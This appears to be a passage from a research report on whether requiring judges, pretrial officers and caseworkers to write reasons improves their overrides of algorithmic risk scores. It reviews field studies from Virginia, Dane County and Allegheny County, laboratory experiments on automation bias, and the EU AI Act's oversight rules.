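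In a study Albright cites, Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined cases with calculation errors on guideline worksheets and found that sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations. This suggests that the recommendations themselves affect sentences, but it remains unknown how much of judges' adherence to them comes from having to explain a departure.

Most of the Virginia judges in the survey opposed a rule requiring them to give a written reason for denying a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. They evidently expected the rule to take up their time or limit their freedom. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) ask why decision-makers so often fail to use risk assessments consistently, and call for clearer rules on how judges should use them. Virginia could test the written-reason rule cheaply by introducing it in some courts a year before the others.

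### What Virginia's judges did with the score

In the full study of the reform, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac find that introducing the score lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low scores. They find no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result. As in Kentucky, judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

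Age explains part of the disappointing result. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 35-year-old. They stayed lenient toward young defendants with high scores. Many of these decisions look like poor overrides if reoffending is the only measure, but the judges may have judged the risk correctly. They were also weighing blame and punishment, which the score does not measure.

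Written reasons would help to tell such cases apart, since the data otherwise show only that the judge didn't follow the score. A judge who writes "He is only 19" disagrees about what sentences are for, and the legislature could settle that by taking age out of the score or telling judges to give it less weight. If the reason is "He has a job and has stopped using drugs", the judge is making a claim about risk that researchers could check against later convictions.

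Virginia's risk assessment for sex offences works in the opposite direction. Since 2001, a high score has raised the top of the guideline range, so a judge can impose a much longer sentence without having to explain it. If having to write an explanation had been holding judges back, sentences for high scorers should have risen. In *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac report that sentences for sex offences fell overall after the change, so removing the duty to explain longer sentences did not produce a general increase. The assessment may have reassured judges about the many defendants who did not score high.

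### Pennsylvania: a score that judges ignore

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool shows that a score may matter little when it comes without a recommended sentence. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in the state and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the new tool. Some called it useless or a waste of time. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool so that it mainly indicated when a judge might want more information about a defendant. Pruss attributes the neglect to this change, local habits in preparing reports on defendants, and poor communication with judges, more than to distrust of algorithms.

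A duty to justify overrides would make no difference in such a court, because the tool doesn't recommend a sentence for the judge to override. A two-sided duty would at least require judges to mention the score, if only in a standard paragraph like the Barcelona court's.

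## Are the overrides right? Pretrial courts and the Allegheny County child-protection hotline

A duty to give reasons improves decisions only if it stops bad overrides more often than good ones, and researchers can't tell whether it does from override rates like those from Kentucky and Virginia. To measure override quality, they need to know what would have happened under the other decision, but when a judge jails someone, they can't observe what that person would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that evidence on when overrides help is still limited. The best evidence comes from a comparison of bail judges in one city, a randomised trial in Wisconsin, and a software fault in Allegheny County that showed workers wrong scores.

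### Judges compared with the algorithm alone

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores defendants on the risk that they will miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release, release with regular check-ins, or detention. Judges could depart from the recommendation and did so in 18% of cases. Defendants went free in 54% of the cases where the tool recommended detention, and stayed in jail in 12% of those where it recommended release.

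The 18% leaves out a common disagreement over money bail, which judges demanded in about 47% of cases although the tool never recommends it. The researchers looked only at whether the defendant went free, so if the tool recommended release and the defendant paid bail, the case doesn't count as an override.

By law, bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Misconduct is therefore a fairer measure of override quality here than in Virginia, where sentencing judges could be lenient towards a young defendant for reasons unrelated to risk.

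Counting misconduct would still be unfair to lenient judges, who take more risks because they release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those released miss court or are arrested. The researchers estimate how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had released the 80 people with the lowest scores instead. An estimate of 11 would mean the judge's overrides increased misconduct, and an estimate of 15 would mean they reduced it. A judge who releases more people but follows the algorithm's ranking would do as well as the algorithm.

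The algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers have to estimate what those people would have done if released. Cases reach the judges on a given shift more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers plot defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against the judge's release rate, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing. From this line, they estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested if everyone had gone free. They repeat this for defendants below various score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's results at different release rates.

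By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and their overrides did more harm than good. The other 10%, about six judges, did better. On average, judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random.

That last figure is uncertain, because its standard error is 14 percentage points and it depends on small differences in the extended line. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released offended or missed court. If 14.7% of all defendants would have done so had everyone been released, the rate among those jailed would have been only about 9%, which means the judges jailed the safer people. But if the overall rate were 15.7%, one standard error higher, the rate among those jailed would have been about 15%, almost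 the same as among those released. Without the line, the data are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more reliable than the comparison with chance, but it also depends on the line being accurate.

### What sets the better judges apart

The better judges override about as often as the others, and for defendants who look similar on paper. They also resemble the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. They are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which is the only notable difference in their backgrounds.

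The better judges' advantage seems to come from information the tool lacks, such as a defence lawyer's account of a defendant's ties to the city. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that the unrecorded facts they used helped. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions, so whatever they added to the recorded facts made their decisions less accurate. The same split appeared among police officers in Manchester, who had no score to override.

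After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. The better judges largely did not react this way. They also generally narrowed the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, while the weaker judges widened it.

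These results suggest that making every override take more work would reduce misconduct on average, if the rule discouraged good and bad overrides equally. But a court that wanted to exempt the few judges whose overrides help could not identify them by their override rates. Asking judges to name a fact that the tool doesn't count would do little to stop them from reacting to an unrelated violent crime, because a judge would be unlikely to give that as a reason and might not be aware of it. These effects are inferences, because the study compared judges with an algorithm and didn't test the effect of requiring reasons.

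### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial there of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and criminal history. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the commissioner only if the case number was even. The score came with a recommendation, which the commissioner could accept, modify or ignore. A clerk assigned case numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not influence them, so the two groups of defendants were alike.

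The early results cover 1,891 cases. Signature bonds went to 705 of the 943 defendants whose score the commissioner did not see and 705 of the 948 whose score the commissioner did see. Imai and colleagues found that showing the commissioner the score had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the same decisions with the recommendations, including ones the commissioner never saw.

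| Recommendation | Decision differed, recommendation hidden | Decision differed, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| All cases | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

Seeing the recommendation made the commissioner about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with it. But decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time even when the commissioner couldn't see it, so most of the agreement in this court was not deference.

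The recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the commissioner requires cash bail from people who would offend or miss court on a signature bond, and accepts a signature bond from everyone else. They can't see what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but because cases were randomly assigned to the two groups, each group should contain about the same share of people who would offend or miss court. If one group has fewer such people among those released on a signature bond, the commissioner must have required cash bail from more of them in that group. The error rates in the two groups did not differ significantly. The commissioner also did not become better at choosing which recommendations to override.

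Following the recommendation every time would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. This is compatible with the finding that an algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, because the two comparisons measure different things. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the commissioner imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues count this extra harshness against the tool, whereas Angelova and colleagues remove such differences by holding the release rate fixed. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them, in which case many downward overrides will be right.

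The result also depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is considered to be, compared with failing to anticipate an offence or a missed court date. For violent crime, the commissioner's own decisions were preferable to the tool's if an unnecessary bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a failure to anticipate an offence. For missed court dates, an unnecessary bail had to count at least 1.63 times as much as a failure to anticipate a non-appearance. Below those values, the data did not favour either side. A court would have to decide how to weigh these errors before it could say whether a duty to give reasons was stopping the wrong overrides.

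Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found somewhat clearer changes in decisions in their final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

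Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations: the score separated risky from safe defendants poorly, and bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that the type of bail would have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect overrides would have prevented few offences, and a rule that led to better overrides could not have improved these outcomes much, though it could still have spared people an unnecessary payment.

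According to Raji and Liu, a single judge handled all the cases in the original study, so the early results may reflect one person's habits. The trial also tested whether seeing a score matters, not whether having to explain an override does. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that commissioners don't have to follow the recommendations.

The county could use the same method to test a requirement to give written reasons. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The county could then use the last digit of the case number to select the cases in which the commissioner must write a reason for departing from the score.

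### How pretrial staff make and record overrides

A pretrial officer may change a scoring tool's recommendation before a judge sees it. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and on observations of work in eight places. Virginia's pretrial officers interview defendants in jail and enter their answers into a scoring tool. The tool combines the risk level with the type of charge and recommends release or detention.

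An officer who disagrees enters a different recommendation and justifies it to the court in a short paragraph. Only officers who disagree have to give reasons, and the system records who made each override. State guidelines also tell officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations. In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, a pretrial officer needs a supervisor's approval to override. Officers there generally follow the tool, and when they override it, they usually recommend something harsher.

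Virginia's officers have found that they can get around the 15% limit on overrides by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court in writing, without formally changing the recommendation. The judge then learns of the officer's doubts, but the case doesn't count as an override. For these officers, the limit seems to be a bigger obstacle than the effort of writing a paragraph. One officer overrode the tool so often that the state questioned him, though it never sanctioned him. Another believed that nobody should override it.

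Officers can also change the answers that go into the score, as Polish job counsellors did. One officer told Riley that in borderline cases they went back to the employment and drug-use answers to see whether a change would alter the recommendation, and sometimes kept the change. Others interpret the rules differently. Two officers in the same agency disagreed on whether a defendant needed to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed. A supervisor who reads only the written justifications would miss both the changed answers and the differences in interpretation.

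Officers told Riley they often overrode the tool for people charged with rape, murder or child sexual abuse. Many people charged with child sex offences have no criminal record, so the tool may recommend release. Officers also overrode release recommendations for people with serious drug problems. One asked what she was supposed to do with a homeless daily heroin user who might die if released. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses, so her override might be well founded and still look like a mistake in the data. Another officer might recommend release and counselling for the same person.

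Fear of blame explains some of these overrides better than new information about risk does. One officer always recommended against bond in rape cases so that the judge would be responsible for any release, saying "let the judge override me." A written override can expose an official to blame, but this officer risked more blame by following a recommendation to release. One agency added a disclaimer to every report that the recommendations did not reflect its staff's opinions, because prosecutors had been blaming officers for them. Having to write a paragraph would not stop officials from overriding defensively, because they could cite the seriousness of the charge.

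Some defendants never receive a score that anyone could override. Virginia's tool requires an interview, and officers in one area suspected that jail staff were falsely reporting that defendants had refused, to avoid arranging it. A public defender said that courts held a missing interview against the defendant. Riley's own interviews show how such practices work but can't establish how common the practices are or how many of the overrides were right.

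### Asking a supervisor in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's hotline workers need a supervisor's approval to close a call flagged "mandatory" without an investigation. The flag depends only on the predicted risk of placement outside the home, but the displayed score may instead reflect the risk of another call. If a child scores 20 for another call but 12 for placement, the worker sees a 20 and can still close the call without a supervisor's approval.

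This approval requirement is a form of the duty to give reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe no requirement to record a reason, but a worker who wants to close a flagged call presumably has to persuade the supervisor. In conversation, the supervisor can question a weak reason before the decision takes effect, though this may leave no record for a later reviewer. The duty applies only to downward overrides.

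The rule did not make the flag mandatory in practice. Workers investigated 66% of flagged calls, and the rest were closed despite the extra step. The 66% may include calls that a worker wanted to close but a supervisor insisted on investigating, so it does not measure how often workers agreed with the flag.

### What happened when the screen was wrong

After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a fault caused its database searches to return zeros for some facts about families. Researchers later recalculated the scores from corrected data. In a fuller 2022 analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 10,946 calls from the first 17 months. The displayed score matched the recalculated one in only 22% of calls. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, although most of the errors were small. The fault also removed far more flags than it added.

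| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flag was due | 891 | 1,958 |
| Flag was not due | 41 | 8,056 |

Workers dealt well with scores that were too low. The first analysis covered calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the investigated calls, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Workers could listen to the caller and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct history. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed.

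The workers don't seem to have noticed the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected it if the screen had shown the facts behind each score, though they might also have trusted that summary and stopped checking the records.

The evidence on wrongly shown flags is more mixed. Workers investigated 57% of wrongly flagged calls, compared with 66% of all flagged calls, which suggests that they caught some of the errors. But the 2022 analysis included only 41 wrongly flagged calls, so the 9-point gap could easily be due to chance. The analysis also found signs that the flag misled workers. They seemed more likely to investigate wrongly flagged calls than similar calls without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither difference was statistically significant by the study's standard.

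Workers thus corrected errors most successfully when they did not need approval. They could investigate a call with a low score without asking anyone, but needed permission to close one that the software had wrongly flagged. This requirement may have discouraged some good downward overrides. It is equally possible that workers were more cautious about closing a call than about opening an investigation, since a mistaken closure could leave a child in danger.

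The fault that produced the wrong scores was also not a random experiment, because it affected some kinds of families more than others and the researchers could partly predict which scores would be wrong. Calls with scores that were too low may also have sounded more alarming on the phone, in which case workers would have investigated them regardless of the score. If workers closed a call without investigating, the researchers don't know whether the family needed services, so they can't count the children left in danger.

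### Why the approval rule's effect remains unknown

The 1,958 calls with missing flags offer the best available evidence of the approval rule's effect, because workers could close them without approval. If the rule had strongly discouraged closures, workers should have investigated a smaller share of these calls than of the 891 that carried the flag, but they investigated both groups at about the same rate. However, most of the calls with missing flags also had scores that were too low, and such calls tended to be more serious than others with the same recalculated score.

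In one version of the 2022 analysis's regression, which accounts for whether the score was too high or too low, a missing flag is associated with an investigation rate about 4.5 percentage points lower. Even this small difference can't be credited to the approval rule, because the word "mandatory" disappeared from the screen along with the need for approval. The displayed scores may also have been further off when the flag was missing.

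Comparing calls before and after the tool's introduction has the same weakness. The share of calls investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that met the criteria for a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. The score, the flag and the approval rule were introduced at the same time. De-Arteaga and colleagues say they can't identify how each part affected decisions.

Their data do show that letting workers depart from the score had a benefit apart from accuracy, because the workers' use of other information reduced the racial disparity in investigations. Workers investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap would have been 15 points if the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest displayed scores. The study does not show that each of the workers' decisions was right for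 the child.

The county could isolate the rule's effect by showing the same score and flag for every high-risk call, but varying whether a worker must obtain approval, write a reason or do neither. Deliberately showing wrong scores would reveal more about how people catch errors, but De-Arteaga and colleagues consider that unethical when the calls concern real children. Researchers can do it in a laboratory, where a bad decision harms nobody.

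## Laboratory experiments on having to justify a decision made with a machine's advice

In a laboratory, researchers can give participants advice that the researchers know is wrong and require only some participants to justify how they use it. This lets them separate the effect of having to justify a decision from the effect of the advice, which nobody could do in Allegheny County. But most participants have been students or people recruited online, and their bad decisions put no one in danger.

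### A simulated flight with an unreliable aid

In the best-known experiment, from 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants flew simulated flights with an automated aid, and some had to justify their strategies and results. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that accountability reduced omission and commission errors and improved overall task performance. According to *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, the improvement came from holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

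*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on related experiments, describes the group's simulation. Students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target while also watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. It did not announce 6 of the 100 events, and it gave a wrong instruction in another 6. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were.

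On average they still missed 2.4 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid, and they followed 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 89, compared with 84 for those without it. An imperfect aid can therefore be worth having even though it causes errors that people would not make alone.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some of them that they must check every instruction, and showed half of them the word "Verify" on the screen each time. Neither reminder reduced these errors, nor did adding a second crew member. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

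Participants in the 2000 experiment had to answer for their overall performance, including the times they followed the aid, whereas most override rules require officials to give reasons only when they depart from the algorithm's advice.

A smaller experiment also suggests that accountability helps most when the machine is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

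The result was weaker with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the aid more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Airline pilots already expect an investigation after a serious mistake, so being accountable to an experimenter may have added little, and the same could be true of police officers.

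### When expecting to explain oneself improves thinking

Psychologists studied accountability for years before anyone applied it to automation. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asking when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. According to the summary in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), accountability in most situations helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know what their audience thought.

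Both conditions follow from what people are trying to achieve. Someone who doesn't know what the audience thinks has to prepare for several possible objections, and can do so only by considering the evidence on each side. Someone who knows the audience's opinion will find it easier to agree with it. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) describes both reactions, and adds that people who know what their audience thinks may more often rationalise a decision they have already made.

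Many override rules have a timing problem, because an officer typically sees the score and decides to depart from it before reaching the box for the reason. Having to fill in the box may have affected the decision if the officer knew about it from the start. Otherwise, the easiest thing to write is a defence of the decision already made. The text may look the same in both cases, so a supervisor can't tell from reading it whether the duty to give a reason improved the decision.

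In an experiment reported in *Effects of Rater Accountability*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 students rate people's work performance from a videotaped simulation. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing rated more accurately, but they also shifted their ratings towards an answer the experimenters had hinted at. A risk score is a much stronger hint. If officers think their superiors want them to follow it, having to write reasons could make them more obedient without making them more careful.

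People may also defend the habits of their own group. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment in which managers predicted how much consumers would like 12 advertisements, calls this "policy bolstering". Managers who must justify their predictions can fall back on the decision method their side of the business prefers, which may make agreement harder. Detectives and victim-support specialists assessing the same case could react similarly.

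Other experiments found little or no effect. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) made participants justify their judgements in randomly chosen rounds of two experiments that involved no machine advice. Having to justify their judgements made people less confident but did not change how accurate the judgements were or how people reached them. *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (INFORMS, 2000) describes a study of working auditors and salespeople, who tended to distort new information in favour of whichever option was ahead. Accountability reduced the distortion only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent. Like the pilots, the auditors may have been so used to having their work reviewed that the experiment changed little.

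### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Requiring officers to give reasons is usually a form of process accountability, since the officer writes them before anyone knows whether the woman will be attacked. This seems fairer than holding the officer accountable for the outcome, because a sound decision can end badly. Whether it also leads to better decisions depends on the task.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. When each piece counted separately, people judged better if they had to answer for the process rather than the outcome. When the meaning of one piece depended on another, that advantage disappeared. The study attributes the advantage to process accountability improving analytical thinking, in which people work out how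 much each fact should count.

VioGén already does the analytical part by adding up fixed weights, so officers can contribute most when facts combine in a way that a sum misses. For example, a man's move to another city usually makes his former partner safer, but not if she moved there last month to get away from him. If the laboratory result carries over, process accountability offers the least advantage where a good override would be most valuable. This is only a possibility, because the experiments did not involve risk scores or overrides.

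### Written reasons for accepting and for rejecting AI advice

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested something very close to a two-sided duty to give reasons. Students in a data science course at a US university each wrote a short proposal for analysing data. The language model GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four of which the researchers had designed to be wrong. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure.

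All the students saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes. In one group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. In the other, 64 students also had to write a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection.

| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |
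| Median time for all eight, students who accepted everything | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time for all eight, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students accepted far fewer flawed suggestions when they had to justify their decisions in writing, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They accepted slightly more sound suggestions, which could be due to chance, but there is no sign that writing made them distrust good advice. If each rejection counts as an override, the override rate rose from 27% to about 37%, and the share of overrides that were right rose from 65% to 81%.

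These results go against the idea that the duty matters only because writing takes effort. In the cost model from the beginning of the report, requiring equal paperwork for agreeing and disagreeing leaves decisions unchanged. Here decisions changed a great deal, so the students probably thought more carefully. However, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were wrong. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the results on its own, because suspicious students should have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. To test these explanations, they propose adding a group that writes something equally long but unrelated to the quality of the advice.

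In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did so. Almost the same share accepted all eight when they had to decide on each one separately. A technical fault made the third group's other answers unusable, but the comparison still suggests that an agency will gain little by adding a confirmation button to a risk score.

The written reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed advice typically wrote something like "worth adding" or repeated the benefits the AI had promised. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with "Not really necessary." Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory said it was false or doubtful, while 18 objected solely that it was irrelevant or contradicted their own argument. Those 18 made the right decision for a reason that could lead them to reject a sound counterargument next time. A supervisor could notice this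 by reading the reasons, but not from an override rate or a later count of good outcomes.

Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see. Suppose instead that one in ten is flawed and students accept sound and flawed suggestions at the same rates as before. Out of 100 suggestions, students who only click would reject 3 or 4 flawed ones and 17 sound ones. Those who write reasons would reject about 6 flawed ones and 13 sound ones. The share of overrides that are correct would rise from 17% to 32%, so most would still be mistakes. Students might also become less watchful if they rarely saw bad advice.

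Students who did not accept every suggestion took about 37 seconds per suggestion when they had to give reasons and 15 seconds when they did not. The extra 22 seconds are far less than the ten minutes assumed in the earlier illustration, but the students wrote only a few words about each proposal, which would not be enough to explain a decision about someone's safety. Tao and colleagues report no ratings of how hard the students found the task. In Wilkins's experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner, and half expected an interview afterwards. Expecting the interview changed both players' scores and how many resources people shared with their partner. None of the six workload ratings differed significantly between the two groups, although a sample of 40 is large enough to detect only a large difference.

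None of these experiments required people to give reasons only when they rejected the machine's advice. If Tao and colleagues had done so, students could have accepted everything in under a minute without writing anything, and the requirement might have reduced rejections instead of improving them. Researchers could test this in a single class by adding a fourth group to the same experiment.

### Other ways to slow people down

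Requiring people to decide before they see the machine's advice can also make them think. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a test of this, inspired by the RisCanvi prison tool, with 150 people in Spain. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty, and an AI system gave them wrong assessments either before or after they made their own judgement. They were less accurate when the wrong assessment came first. The participants were members of the public, not prison staff or judges.

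Recording a first judgement also shows researchers what the person would have done alone. Guo and colleagues use such judgements to calculate how well a person could have done by combining their own information with the machine's. A written reason doesn't show what the person would have done alone, because someone who writes "I agree because he has a record" might have reached the same conclusion without the score, or might have looked for a reason only after seeing it.

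Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, studied people deciding whether two pictures showed the same face. Delaying the AI's advice and showing it only in some cases reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. Requiring written reasons in the student experiment did not have this drawback. The two tasks are very different, though, and people comparing faces may have little to reason about.

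Extra steps also don't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI system steered people towards worse choices, such as a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Without any help, people followed its recommendations 72% of the time. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 54%, and the share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. Versions that included a step designed to force people to think did not significantly reduce how often they followed the recommendations. This doesn't prove that the extra step did harm, but it suggests that a clear warning may work better than more effort when the system has already detected a problem, which is rarely the case with risk scores.

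Feedback may be more useful than either. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave faulty advice. Half received a small bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Because the experiment combined the bonus with the feedback, it can't show which helped. Police officers could not get immediate feedback, since an attack may come months later or never.

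### People who cannot tell when the score is right

Careful thought helps little when someone lacks the knowledge to evaluate the advice. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had people recruited online predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also poorly judged both the score's accuracy and their own. Seeing the score raised their risk predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

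The participants were lay people with a short description of each defendant, so the result does not measure how well experienced judges evaluate a score. It does show that requiring reasons can't give people an accurate understanding of the score. Someone who mistakenly believes that a score is unreliable for young men can write a sincere and detailed reason for every bad override. Tao and colleagues raise the same concern about their students. Some of those who recognised the invented theory already knew the subject, so requiring reasons may mostly help the people who need it least.

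The officers in Manchester differed in a similar way, because some used facts outside the questionnaire well and others were misled by them. If having to justify an override in writing makes both groups think harder about those facts, it might help the first group and do little for the second. Officers would then need training before the requirement took effect. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias, but they had gauges that were always correct, and training cannot give police officers an equally reliable way to check a risk score.

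### An officer with a queue, a victim and a superior

The participants in these experiments were students, pilots and people recruited online. None of the experiments had working police officers, probation officers or judges justify overrides of a risk score, so any effect on such officials has to be inferred, and some of the inferences are stronger than others.

Most plausibly, written reasons will become routine. Students repeated stock phrases within a single exercise of eight decisions, and an officer may complete hundreds of assessments a year. Routine reasons can look like Kentucky's "flight risk" or the Barcelona court's standard paragraph. No experiment here followed people long enough to measure how quickly a benefit fades, which Wilkins also names as an open question.

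Time pressure from a queue of cases probably makes decisions worse. In another of the experiments that PsyPost describes, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy, while people continued to rely heavily on the AI. This is stronger support for the worry about busy officers than the Spanish workload evidence, although puzzles are a poor substitute for police work. If an agency requires officers to give reasons but doesn't give them more time, they may spend less time questioning the victim and so make better-documented decisions with less information.

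More time doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow the AI more often when it was wrong. That difference was only a trend, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that officers will examine a score more critically because a life may depend on it, or that taking longer proves that a duty to give reasons is working.

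A police officer interviewing a victim has a different task from the students in these experiments. Skitka's students could check the aid against a gauge, and Tao's could compare a suggestion with their own text. The officer has to assess a frightened person's account, and no one can tell that evening whether the score is right. Researchers can count good and bad overrides after one laboratory session, but they would need thousands of cases to do so in a police force. However, having to write down what the victim says could ensure that it reaches the next officer.

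An agency can change who reviews an officer's reasons more easily than it can change the rest of the setting. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people classified images over 50 rounds with the help of AI recommendations. Concern about how their choices looked to someone they had just met distorted their decisions, even when this hurt their performance. A sergeant has far more influence over an officer than a new acquaintance does, and the officer usually knows what the sergeant thinks of the score. The research that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed suggests it would be better to tell officers before the assessment that someone whose opinion of the score they don't know will read a sample of their reasons, including reasons for agreeing with the score.

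Agencies would need to test such an arrangement before relying on it. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends introducing changes in phases, with controlled field trials. A registered experiment due to run until December 2027, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), is studying how people use an AI forecasting tool when they are accountable for its errors. It could show whether this accountability makes people check the tool's advice or just avoid using it.

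## Who answers for the decision: European law and the dispute over human oversight

A police officer who trusts a bad recommendation may have to answer to a superior, a court or the victim's family, while a student who does so in an experiment loses very little. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require that officials be able to override high-risk AI systems, but not that they write down their reasons for doing so. Legal scholars disagree about whether such human oversight puts responsibility on the right people.

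### What the AI Act requires

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in an annex. One of these is helping police assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and the European Commission calls domestic violence risk assessment a "classic example".

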